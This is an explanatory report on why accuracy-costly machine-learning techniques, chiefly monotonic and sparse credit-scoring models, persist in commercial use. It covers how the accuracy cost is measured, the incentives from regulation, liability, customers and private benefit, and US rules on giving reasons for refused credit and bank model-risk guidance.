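# Which accuracy-costly machine-learning techniques survived commercial competition, and why

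## What counts as an accuracy cost, and what counts as survival?

Companies use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones, to predict who will repay a loan, click on an advertisement or do well in a job. Some techniques make such a model fairer, easier to explain or less likely to expose personal data. A lender can force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises (a monotonic constraint), or use a model small enough for a person to read in full (a sparse model). A technology company can add random noise to what it releases so that no one person's data changes the result much (differential privacy). These techniques often make predictions worse. AI safety researchers call this kind of loss the alignment tax, meaning the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system safer. Some of these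 techniques have lasted in commercial products, though it isn't obvious why, since a company that accepts such a loss gives an advantage to competitors that don't.

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, gives the case of a lender choosing between two models that each rank ten loan applicants from safest to riskiest. Five of the applicants will repay and five will default. The standard score for a ranking is AUC, the "area under the curve", which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the measure this way to radiologists, with a diseased and a healthy patient as the pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

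The accuracy cost of a technique is the predictive performance, or the revenue that depends on it, that a firm loses by using it. Suppose a lender compares two models on a benchmark of five repayers and five defaulters, which make 25 repayer-defaulter pairs. The first model orders 20 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.80, and the second orders 18, for an AUC of 0.72, but the lender can explain only the second to its customers. If the lender uses the second model for that reason, the accuracy cost on this benchmark is 0.08 of AUC.

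But the lender may have money for only three loans. The three safest applicants are two repayers and a defaulter under the first model and three repayers under the second, so the model with the lower AUC makes more money. With money for five loans, the first model does better again, because its top five include four repayers and the second model's include three. AUC gives equal weight to every pair, including pairs near the bottom of the list, where this lender never makes a decision.

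Mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments on home loans, face the same problem when they have limited cash to buy back delinquent loans. *The Financing of Debt Relief* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that AUC measures the value of a ranking averaged over all possible levels of funding, provided every buyback is profitable. Each firm has only one level of funding, so the score with the higher AUC may not be the more valuable one for it. In the paper's example, one score has an AUC of 0.70 and identifies a fifth of borrowers as certain to recover, while another has an AUC of 0.80 and splits borrowers into a good half and a bad half. A firm that can fund 7% of the loans gets two-thirds more value from the score with the lower AUC, while a firm that can fund 86% gets 2.4 times as much from the score with the higher AUC.

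### Where the cost falls

Most published figures for accuracy cost are benchmark figures. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) reports the drop in AUC from an unconstrained credit model to a constrained one, as a fraction of the unconstrained model's AUC. This measure is easy to compute and to compare across datasets, but it depends on how well each model was tuned. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), AI coding agents improved a model that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and language model. The AUC of identical runs typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01, and on flights from a later year the improved models kept only a third of their gain. So a gap of 0.01 between one constrained and one unconstrained model could be luck in the tuning, and part of the unconstrained model's apparent advantage might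 have disappeared within a year anyway.

Firms care about revenue, which doesn't always move with benchmark scores. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) tested eight fairness methods on seven sets of loan data and estimated the profit per euro lent, using assumed interest earnings and default losses. Ranking the models by AUC and by profit gave similar orders, with a correlation of 0.80. But one method, which altered applicants' data to conceal their age group, raised AUC by 0.82% on average and cut profit by 10.6%.

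Federated learning can shift computing work from a central server to participants' own machines. Each participant trains a copy of a shared model on their own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the data is not pooled. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), a UK government guide for organisations considering privacy technologies, describes a company that improves its voice recognition this way, with the training done on users' devices.

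Delay counts as a cost even when the finished product is just as good. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the loss of a first-mover advantage separately from the money and staff that careful development takes. They are cautious about how much that advantage matters, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle, and sometimes do better as a result.

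The firm is rarely the only one harmed when its model performs worse. A less accurate credit model turns away some people who would have repaid. It also approves some who will default, and the loan can harm them more than a refusal would have. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars as a performance cost. The passenger arrives later, and much of the benefit goes to pedestrians who never bought anything from the manufacturer.

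That last pattern is a problem for any technique that depends on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a market failure in which companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

### When a technique has survived

A technique survives when a company keeps using it in a commercial product, at a setting strong enough to have an effect, while competitors are free not to use it. Pilot projects don't count, nor do published methods that no product uses.

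Law complicates the condition about competitors, because it might keep a technique in use. A law can make it harder to do without a technique and still leave firms the choice. For example, it may require lenders to give a reason for each refused loan but let them decide how to produce one. If a law instead required every competitor to use the same technique, the technique's continued use would be evidence of compliance and would reveal little about competition.

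The condition about settings matters because most of these techniques can be applied at different strengths. In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, narrowing the gap in error rates between younger and older applicants to below 0.2 cost about 4.9% of profit on average, and closing it completely cost more than 35%. Two lenders that both announce a fairness constraint could therefore be giving up very different shares of their profit.

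Nominal adoption is the use of a technique at a setting too weak to do what it is meant to do. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci, 2025) argues that much commercial differential privacy may be nominal. Some companies advertise the technique without disclosing their settings, which leaves outsiders with no assurance of any protection. Because a weak setting has a low accuracy cost, counting nominal adoption as survival would overstate how well accuracy-costly techniques survive commercial competition.

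### Why a firm would keep it

Askell and colleagues name three outside pressures on companies to make products safe: market forces, liability law and regulation. For accuracy costs, it helps to split market forces in two, making four forces in all, because a customer who prefers a private product and a firm that finds its own use for privacy will respond to different things.

Regulation is a public rule enforced by an agency, while liability is the threat of a lawsuit from the people harmed. According to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), private lawsuits suit cases where victims know who injured them, as in a breach of contract, and there is a case for public enforcement where victims cannot easily find out. A refused loan applicant falls somewhere in between, because they know which lender refused them but can't tell from one refusal whether the model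 treats people like them worse than others.

User demand means that customers are willing to pay more, or to stay, because of the technique. But customers mostly cannot inspect a model. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer of an AI system to an airline passenger, who cannot evaluate the aviation software.

Private benefit is a gain to the firm that does not depend on laws, lawsuits or customer preferences. For example, federated learning can let an organisation use data that its partners could not hand over directly. A constraint that keeps a credit model from behaving absurdly may save the lender time checking it.

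Polinsky and Shavell's basic model of lawbreaking is a single comparison. A party breaks a rule if the gain from doing so is larger than the fine, and the gain can simply be the money saved by skipping a precaution. When punishment is uncertain, the expected penalty (its size times its probability) takes the place of the fine. With the other two forces added, a firm keeps a costly technique when:

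*profit lost < expected penalties avoided + customer revenue gained + private benefit*

In an invented example, a constraint on a lender's credit model costs $2m a year in lost profit but saves $0.6m a year in model checking. It also removes a 5% yearly chance of a $30m penalty, an expected saving of $1.5m a year. Customers don't notice the constraint, so it adds no revenue. The benefits total $2.1m a year, $0.1m more than the cost, so the lender keeps the constraint. If the chance of the penalty falls below about 4.7%, the lender drops it.

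The lender keeps this constraint because the avoided penalty and the savings together are worth more than its $2m cost. Neither is worth that much alone, so the constraint's survival depends on both the law and the lender's own interest. The margin is thin, and the lender would drop the constraint if the regulator checked slightly less often, even if the law stayed the same.

Under the rule, harm to third parties matters only if somebody turns it into a penalty or a lost sale. A penalty also can't take more than the firm has, so a small company that could cause very large harm has too little to lose. But Askell and colleagues point out that companies consist of people who care what their products do, and they treat the purely profit-seeking firm as a kind of worst case. It therefore seems right to read the rule as describing the least that firms will do, since some will do more.

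### Telling the forces apart

Outsiders can't see how a firm weighs lost accuracy against a technique's benefits, so the evidence has to come from what the firm does. The most useful comparison is between places where a rule applies and places where it doesn't. If a lender constrains its models for consumer loans, where it must explain refusals, but not its marketing models, the rule is probably the main reason for the constraint. This isn't proof, because the marketing models might also lose more accuracy if constrained.

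A better test comes when a rule lapses or a court settlement expires, because the expected penalty drops while the other costs and benefits stay roughly the same. In the invented example, the lender would then have $0.6m of benefit against $2m of cost and would remove the constraint. Continued use would suggest that something else was sustaining it, though perhaps only after a few years, because replacing a working system costs money and a firm may expect the rule to return.

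The strength of a privacy or fairness setting helps to identify user demand. Customers who cannot see the setting reward a firm for announcing it, so the firm can choose a weak setting and still be rewarded while losing almost no accuracy. A strong setting that outsiders can check is therefore better evidence of commitment than the firm's statements.

It also matters who bears the accuracy loss. Schneider and colleagues note that the noise needed to protect individuals damages small datasets more than large ones, so it does the most harm to smaller companies and under-represented groups. If a large platform adds noise and its small business customers absorb most of the error, the platform itself loses little. The technique's survival is then weak evidence of whether firms will accept accuracy losses of their own.

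Even with these tests, the record is easy to misread, because the techniques still in use may be the ones that never reduced accuracy much. Koklev found that monotonic constraints lowered AUC by between 0 and 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on large datasets. If big lenders keep using a technique that lowers AUC by 0.2%, they still might not keep one that lowers it by 10%.

Costs also fall as methods improve, so an old measurement can make a technique look unprofitable after it has begun to pay for itself. Monotonic constraints are now built into the three popular software libraries that Koklev tested, so a lender doesn't have to write its own. If better methods cut the constraint's cost in the invented example from $2m to $0.5m, the savings in model checking alone would cover it, and the lender would keep the constraint even without a law. An observer who knew only the original $2m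 figure would wrongly conclude that the lender kept it because of regulation.

Firms have good reason to announce that they have adopted a privacy or fairness technique, but not that they have turned it off or down. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that branding often drives the adoption of anonymisation. Public lists of adopters therefore probably overstate how many firms still use a technique, and they seldom include the setting used. In AI safety too, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but evidence on whether those measures work in the long term is limited.

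## How much accuracy do monotonic and sparse credit models give up?

A scorecard is a table of points that a lender uses to judge loan applicants. Each row covers one fact about the applicant and gives points according to the range the applicant falls in. *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (Wang, Lesner and colleagues, 2020) describes a row for the length of an applicant's credit history. Less than a year of history gives −100 points, less than two years 0, less than four 20, less than eight 40, and anything longer 100. The lender adds the points from all the rows and converts the total into a risk score. Anyone can do this on paper, and the lender can easily tell a refused applicant which row lowered the score most.

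The points come from past loans. For each range, an analyst computes a "weight of evidence":

*weight of evidence = ln(share of all good loans in the range ÷ share of all bad loans in the range)*

A range that contains 20% of the good loans and 10% of the bad ones has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.69. A range with equal shares of both has a weight of 0. A statistical fit then turns these weights into points. Wang and colleagues adjusted their ranges by hand until risk only rose or only fell along each row, so their scorecard was monotonic before any machine learning.

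Gradient-boosted trees replace the table with hundreds of small decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether debt payments take up less than 20% of income. Everyone who ends up in the same final group, or leaf, gets the same value. The software builds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors, and adds up the values from all the trees to make a prediction. Boosted trees pick up combinations that a scorecard misses, because a scorecard gives the same points for a high debt whatever the applicant's income. But nobody can read the result. Koklev tested XGBoost, a popular boosting library, on loans from the American online lending platform Lending Club, and the best settings he found produced 1,000 trees with up to 32 leaves each.

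### How a constraint changes a tree

An unconstrained model of this kind can give an applicant a higher risk for earning more, if a few similar borrowers in the data happened to default. A monotonic constraint rules that out. For an input x that should raise the risk as it increases, XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the library's documentation, gives this condition:

*f(x, other inputs) ≤ f(x′, other inputs) whenever x ≤ x′*

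The condition compares two applicants whose inputs differ only in debt. High-debt borrowers as a group can still be safer than low-debt ones, for example because they earn more.

Suppose a lender's past borrowers defaulted 5% of the time when debt payments took less than 20% of their income, and 11% of the time otherwise. The lender wants predicted risk never to fall as the debt-to-income ratio rises. The algorithm may split borrowers at 20% because the group with the higher ratio also has the higher default rate.

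In the high-debt group, borrowers with ratios between 20% and 40% defaulted 12% of the time, while those above 40% defaulted only 9% of the time, perhaps because the lender approved them only when the rest of the application was strong. An unconstrained tree might well split the group at 40%. The constrained algorithm rejects this split because the predicted default rate would fall as debt rises, and it looks for another threshold or another input. If no candidate passes, the group isn't split. According to the XGBoost documentation, some settings can produce unnecessarily shallow trees for this reason.

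Checking each split isn't enough, though. Suppose the tree next splits the low-debt group by recent late payments (9% default with one, 3% without) and the high-debt group by income (14% for low earners, 6% for high earners). Neither split uses the debt ratio, so neither breaks the rule by itself. But a high earner with a recent late payment has a predicted risk of 9% with low debt and 6% with high debt.

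The algorithm therefore limits the leaf values as well. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how another library, LightGBM, did this at the time. LightGBM took the midpoint between the two sides of the original split, here 8%, as a ceiling for every later leaf on the low-debt side and a floor for every later leaf on the high-debt side. The 9% and the 6% both become 8%, which removes the contradiction. Real boosted trees store adjustments to a running score instead of percentages, but the steps are the same, and the sum of the trees obeys the rule if every tree does.

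In the example, high earners with high debt defaulted 6% of the time, but the model now predicts 8%. Some of this lost accuracy comes from how the software enforces the rule, and better software can avoid it. If the low-debt group had not been split and had stayed at 5%, a prediction of 6% for the high-debt group would have followed the rule, but the midpoint would still have pushed it up to 8%. Auguste and colleagues replaced the midpoint with limits taken from the actual values on the other side, updated as the tree grows. They also discouraged constrained splits near the top of a tree, where such splits restrict the most leaves. On census records of 48,842 people, these changes reduced prediction error by up to 1% early in training compared with LightGBM's method, and by about 0.1% at the model's best point.

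### The Price of Monotonicity

Koklev defines the Price of Monotonicity as the percentage by which constraints lower a model's AUC. The benchmark covered five public datasets and three boosting libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), giving 15 pairs of constrained and unconstrained models. Both models in a pair used the same inputs and the same training and test data, and were tuned over the same grid of up to 625 settings. Koklev constrained an input only where economic reasoning gave a clear direction. To estimate uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 random resamples of the test borrowers, scored both models on each, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

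| Dataset | Records | Constrained inputs | Average loss of AUC, three libraries | Loss with constraints reversed, XGBoost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 1.05 million | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

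Individual results ranged from a 0.5% gain for CatBoost on German Credit to a 2.9% loss for LightGBM on Polish Bankruptcy. The gain could easily be chance, since German Credit has only 300 test borrowers. The Polish loss had a range of 1.3% to 4.6%.

These losses are percentages of the original AUC, and Koklev doesn't give the AUCs. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 1% loss lowers the AUC by 0.008, to 0.792. Out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the constrained model puts eight fewer in the right order. A 2.9% loss would lower the AUC by 0.023, and a 0.2% loss would lower it by 0.0016.

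Koklev suggests that the large accuracy loss on the Polish data comes from having many constrained inputs relative to the amount of data. The Polish models had 41 constraints and only about 350 bankruptcies to learn from. Small size alone doesn't explain the loss, because German Credit is smaller still and lost little. Nor does the share of constrained inputs, because Give Me Some Credit has nearly the same share. Koklev's explanation seems plausible, but five datasets are too few to settle it, and the Polish one is also the only one about companies. On the Taiwanese data, two of the nine constraints apply to codes for education and marital status. A fixed direction is harder to justify for those codes than for late payments, so part of the 1.1% loss may come from questionable constraints.

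AUC also doesn't capture all of the damage. On the Polish data, the constraints raised the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, by about 13%. Higher is worse, and this matters to a lender that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities. A measure focused on finding the rare bankruptcies fell by 14% to 16%. On the other four datasets, the Brier score never rose by more than 2%.

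For the last column of the table, Koklev reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. The average loss in XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Koklev concludes that the constraints bind and that their original directions were right. The test is good evidence about the directions but weaker evidence of how much the correct constraints do, because a constraint that the data already satisfy changes nothing and so doesn't reduce accuracy.

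In the Taiwanese data, the constraint barely changes the AUC, but its effect is clearer in plots of the predictions. The unconstrained model's predicted risk dips at some points as payment delays get longer. The constraint removes these dips, which changes the predicted risk for borrowers at those points.

The uncertainty ranges are too narrow because they account only for chance in which borrowers ended up in the test set. Each dataset was split into training and test data only once, and chance in training and tuning can change the results by about as much as the whole accuracy loss on the Taiwanese data.

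### Which borrowers gain and lose

An average loss of AUC can hide large changes in individual borrowers' predicted risk. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions for individual Lending Club loans from XGBoost models with and without monotonic constraints. The constraints pulled the predictions towards the average, so high risks fell and low risks rose.

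Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which changed the ranking and therefore the AUC. Suppose the constraints lower a defaulter's predicted risk from 30% to 24% and a repayer's from 28% to 25%. The constrained model now wrongly ranks the repayer as the riskier of the two. If every prediction had moved towards the average by the same proportion, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same.

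De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, two members of the team, report in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that the people whose predicted risk went up included low-risk borrowers who were often younger and had higher incomes. If a lender sets interest rates from these predictions, such borrowers pay more, and some defaulters pay less than they should. The constrained model was worse at identifying both very risky and exceptionally safe borrowers. The full team still concluded that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit.

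de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso put the loss of accuracy in the second decimal place, which suggests something like 0.01. That is roughly ten times the loss that Koklev found on loans from the same platform. The two models were built differently. Koklev's had eight inputs, with constraints on income, debt-to-income ratio and FICO score (a widely used American credit score), while the other team's model also relied on the length of the loan and the size of the instalments. It seems that the price depends heavily on which inputs a lender uses and constrains, so a figure for "Lending Club data" doesn't mean much without those details.

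### When a constraint improves the model

Monotonic constraints made the credit model more accurate at Intuit, an accounting software company that lends to small businesses through QuickBooks Capital. Wang and colleagues used tens of thousands of the company's loans and hundreds of inputs from the borrowers' bank transactions. In repeated tests, the constraints raised an XGBoost model's AUC by about 3% and its K-S statistic by an average of 8%. K-S is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of bad loans and the share of good loans on the risky side. The company has used the constrained model on incoming applications since July 2019.

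Wang and colleagues suspect that the constraints helped by limiting the influence of noise. Some transactions in the bank data were missing or duplicated, and the software that categorised them was right only about 80% of the time. A flexible model can mistake such errors for patterns. A constraint blocks every false pattern that runs against its required direction, and if there are enough of these patterns, the model gains more accuracy than it loses.

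Sill and Abu-Mostafa reported this effect in 1996 in *Monotonicity Hints*. They trained small neural networks on 666 credit card applications, penalising predictions that moved in the wrong direction as an input changed. The average error on new applications was 21.8%, against 23.4% for the best network without the penalty. Without it, violations of monotonicity increased during training as the network began to memorise its data. Such a penalty is most likely to help on datasets this small.

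*How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) offers a larger example, though it is weaker evidence. On Give Me Some Credit, an ordinary neural network had an AUC of 0.795, and a more transparent one with monotonic constraints had 0.802. Chen and Ye treat the two as about equal, which seems right for so small a gap.

Benchmarks may also overstate the accuracy lost, because loan records can be misleading. In some loan data, the default rate doesn't rise steadily with the number of missed payments. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) offers two explanations. Lenders often sell overdue accounts to collection agencies, which use aggressive tactics to get paid. And people with a default on record have trouble getting new credit, so few of them appear in the data, and those who do may be unusual. An unconstrained model can learn from such records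 that more missed payments sometimes mean less risk, and this raises its score if the test data come from the same records. The constrained model might do better on actual applicants despite its lower score, though the paper's experiments don't test this. Testing it would be hard, because lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### How close do sparse models come?

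A sparse model has to be small enough to read, while a monotonic model can have thousands of leaves. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that this stricter limit usually doesn't sacrifice much more accuracy, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. Her argument starts from the fact that many different models often predict a given dataset almost equally well. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple.

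Credit data seem to suit this argument. Many defaults follow a lost job, an illness or a divorce that no application form could reveal. This limits every model's accuracy, and quite different models can come close to that limit. But a good simple model may still be hard to find, and a lender may care about a difference in accuracy that a researcher would call negligible.

One way to search for an accurate readable model is to have a complex model choose its inputs. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used an XGBoost model trained on Lending Club data to find the ten most useful inputs, ranking them with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. It then trained readable models on those ten inputs alone. One was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves up, much as a scorecard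 adds up points. The readable models performed comparably to the original with 88.5% fewer inputs. This supports Rudin, at least for a dataset where a few inputs carry most of the information.

The results on Intuit's loans were more mixed. The scorecard had a K-S of 0.410, better than a neural network (0.385), a random forest, which averages many separate trees (0.390), and another version of boosted trees (0.408). Only the constrained XGBoost model did better, at 0.437. If constraints account for an 8% gain here too, XGBoost without them would have scored about 0.405, slightly worse than the scorecard. This estimate is rough because Wang and colleagues measured the gain in a separate test, but it suggests that the complex model beat the simple one only because of the constraints. Plain logistic regression, also a simple model, scored just 0.335, so the scorecard probably owed much of its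 accuracy to the careful choice of ranges.

Other evidence favours complex models. Koklev cites a 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 algorithms on eight consumer credit datasets. Methods that combine many models, such as random forests, separated good borrowers from bad ones better than traditional techniques. Using data from a major Spanish bank, Alonso and Carbó (2021) also found in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* that machine-learning models outperformed traditional ones. Both results count against older simple models such as logistic regression, but they are weaker evidence against a simple model built with the help of a complex one.

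### What a small loss is worth in money

Researchers have also estimated how much return lenders give up by using readable models, based on the records of a leading trade credit insurer, which covers suppliers against customers who don't pay. They trained models on European companies' records from 2019, with some earlier defaults added, and tested them on the following three years. In the simulation, the lender lent €100 to every company a model graded as acceptable, charged more interest where the predicted risk was higher, and lost 45% of what it was owed when a company defaulted.

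The simulated lender earned about 15 to 20 basis points a year more with the best black-box model, a neural network, than with the best readable model. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so on €1bn of loans the difference would be €1.5m to €2m a year. The difference equals 30% to 40% of the 50-basis-point commercial margin the lender charged to pay for its capital and staff. The neural network's advantage over older methods such as logistic regression was about 25 to 30 basis points. The gap also widened when the lender accepted riskier companies.

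The neural network was the most profitable model but had one of the lowest AUCs, and across the models there was no sign that a higher AUC meant a higher return. XGBoost had the highest AUC in all three years, but the readable models matched or beat the boosted trees on returns. A lender that had picked XGBoost for its AUC would have lost nothing by switching to the best readable model. The 15 to 20 basis points are therefore a cost only for a lender that would otherwise have chosen the neural network.

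Monotonic constraints didn't account for the cost either. The researchers constrained 10 of the 35 inputs in their readable models, and neither the AUC nor the returns changed much. The readable models had a separate curve for each input, and the researchers left out combinations of inputs to keep the models easy to follow. That omission may explain the lower returns, although they didn't test it.

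Small losses in accuracy add up because a lender makes many loans and may earn little on each. Wang and colleagues estimate that refusing the riskiest 20% of applications would cut QuickBooks Capital's share of bad loans from 8.5% to 4.9%. Out of 10,000 applications, 850 would go bad if the lender approved them all, and refusing the 2,000 that the model rates riskiest would avoid about 458 of those.

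Suppose a slightly less accurate model catches nine fewer bad loans. If the average loan is $19,000 and the lender loses 45% of each bad loan, as in the trade credit simulation, the missed loans cost about $77,000. That is about 5 basis points of the $152m lent across 8,000 loans. QuickBooks Capital charged between 12% and 32% a year, so the loss would have little effect on it. A lender with a margin of 50 basis points would lose a tenth of that margin.

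It is unclear how far the public benchmarks apply to large lenders. Koklev's datasets have between 8 and 64 inputs, and only one has more than 150,000 records, while Intuit drew hundreds of inputs from bank transactions alone. More inputs give a complex model more combinations to use, so sparse models could lose more accuracy by comparison. More inputs also add noise, so monotonic constraints could reduce accuracy less or even improve it, as they did at Intuit. Koklev leaves open whether the measured accuracy losses hold for models in commercial use.

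A lender also has some control over how much accuracy it gives up. Koklev advises constraining only the inputs whose direction of effect is well supported, and leaving free inputs such as age, where the risk can fall and then rise again. A lender may also be able to constrain an input over only part of its range, though Koklev didn't test this.

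## Why do lenders keep constrained credit models?

Surveys show that many lenders use AI for credit decisions, but provide little information about which models they run. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* reports that 54% of European banks used AI to score borrowers in November 2024, but that logistic regression and similar models still dominate default prediction. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of industry respondents worldwide were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling.

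These numbers depend heavily on what counts as AI. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* page on AI lists regression as an AI method, so a bank with an old-fashioned scorecard could appear in the statistics as an AI user. Experian's *The ML divide in credit risk* (2025) counts only advanced algorithms such as XGBoost. For that report, Forrester Consulting surveyed 1,195 decision makers in 11 countries, and 73% agreed that lenders who adopt machine learning will gain a significant long-term advantage. Experian sells these models, so it has an interest in that answer. None of the figures separates constrained machine-learning models from unconstrained ones.

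The best evidence on constraints describes lenders' practices but gives no counts. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, draws on discussions with large American banks. It reports that most lenders combine constraints on the model with tools that explain its predictions afterwards, in widely varying proportions. Some lenders and score vendors severely limit complexity as policy. Others generally require monotonic relationships but allow exceptions where a pattern is strong and intuitive. So constrained models have clearly survived in commercial use, but it isn't known how many lenders use them or how tight the constraints are.

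### The duty to give reasons

American lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements the act. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons must accurately describe factors the model scored, and the lender can't omit any factor that was a principal reason. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders that violate these requirements risk lawsuits from applicants as well as enforcement by a regulator.

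Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 7%. Its unconstrained model has learned a U-shaped relationship between default risk and credit utilisation, the share of available credit a person is using. According to FinRegLab, models often learn this pattern because people who use a moderate share of their credit default less than people who use very little or nearly all of it.

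An applicant uses 2% of her available credit and has a one-year credit history. The model predicts a 9% chance that she will default, compared with an average of 4% for approved applicants. An explanation tool attributes three of the five extra percentage points to her credit utilisation and two to her short history.

The lender's software then matches the biggest factor to a phrase on its standard list, "credit usage too high". This is false, since she uses only 2% of her credit. If she believes the letter and pays that off, her predicted risk won't improve and may get worse. The lender could instead write "credit utilisation", because the CFPB commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and its own example allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". But most people would still take "credit utilisation" to mean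 too much use. "Credit usage too low" would be accurate, but it would sound like advice to borrow more in order to look safer.

A monotonic constraint on utilisation solves the problem. Low use can no longer raise the predicted risk, so it can't be a reason for refusal, and "too high" is true whenever it appears on a notice. If the constraint removes the three points, her predicted risk falls to 6% and the lender approves her. But if people like her do default 9% of the time, the constraint has made the prediction less accurate, and the lender has made a loan it would have preferred to refuse.

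Other patterns can't be stated as a sensible reason for refusing credit. If an unconstrained model has learned a chance rise in defaults among people earning just over $70,000, it might refuse someone partly for earning $72,000. The lender could accurately give "income" as a reason, but the applicant couldn't do anything useful with it.

Lenders can also handle a real pattern without a constraint. FinRegLab describes lenders who add a second input to capture the opposite trend, so that too little credit and too much credit each have their own reason. This keeps the information that a constraint would throw away, but the lender then has to make sure that each applicant gets the right reason.

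### Can explanation tools replace constraints?

One objection is that the law never required constrained models. The CFPB commentary describes two ways to select reasons and accepts any other method that produces substantially similar results. A lender could therefore keep its unconstrained model and work out the reasons afterwards with explanation tools, which don't change the model's predictions and so don't reduce its accuracy. If these tools satisfy the law, a lender that constrains its model to comply is giving up accuracy unnecessarily.

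FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with a poor record. The tool compares the applicant with approved borrowers and finds the eight inputs that counted most against the applicant. Four of them count late payments on bank and store cards over the last 30 and 90 days, with contributions of 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Two measures of utilisation contribute 0.1 each, as do total unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy. A notice listing the top four inputs would cite late payments four times. Instead, the lender adds up related inputs, which gives 0.7 for late payments, 0.2 for utilisation and 0.1 each for the debt and the bankruptcy.

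The lender can also test whether the listed reasons are right. It replaces the applicant's late-payment record with that of a randomly chosen good applicant and runs the model again. If the predicted risk falls and late payments drop off the list, late payments were probably a correct reason. The lender repeats this for each reason and for many applicants.

None of this requires a monotonic model, but it requires a lot of judgement. A tool's explanation depends on whom it compares the applicant with, and many lenders override a default setting that uses a random sample. Early on, some companies trained a second, simpler model to imitate the first and explained the simpler model instead, but FinRegLab reports wide agreement that such explanations are too inaccurate for notices. In its own tests with Stanford economists, many tools based on SHAP performed well, but other tools didn't.

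An explanation tool also can't repair a bad pattern in a model. It can correctly identify an income of $72,000 as a reason for refusal, but the lender still has to send a letter giving that reason or change the model. FinRegLab describes lenders who plot how predicted risk changes with each input, find a pattern that makes no sense and then add a monotonic constraint. These lenders use the tool to find where the model needs a constraint.

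The objection seems right about the law, though. A lender can legally use an unconstrained model if it invests enough in explaining it. The duty to give reasons only makes such a model more expensive to run, so lenders who use constraints are still making a choice.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have a further reason for caution that most other lenders don't. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a wrong or misused model. The guidance covered all kinds of quantitative models and didn't mention machine learning.

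Under SR 11-7, examiners expected people who hadn't built a model to challenge it. These validators asked whether the design made sense, compared predictions with outcomes and kept checking the model during use. Complex or important models needed more scrutiny, and credit decisions usually counted as high-risk.

Model validation gave banks a reason to prefer simple models, although it did not require monotonic constraints. FinRegLab reports that validators focus on whether a complex model is worth its extra difficulty, and that some banks make developers build a traditional model as well so that validators can compare the two. Developers also have to justify any strange pattern they want to keep in a model. If a validator rejects a major design choice late in the process, the team may have to redo much of the work.

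SR 11-7 was officially only guidance, but examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30bn in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers ordinary credit-scoring models. Supervisors can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that the bank becomes unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on how to examine credit-scoring models.

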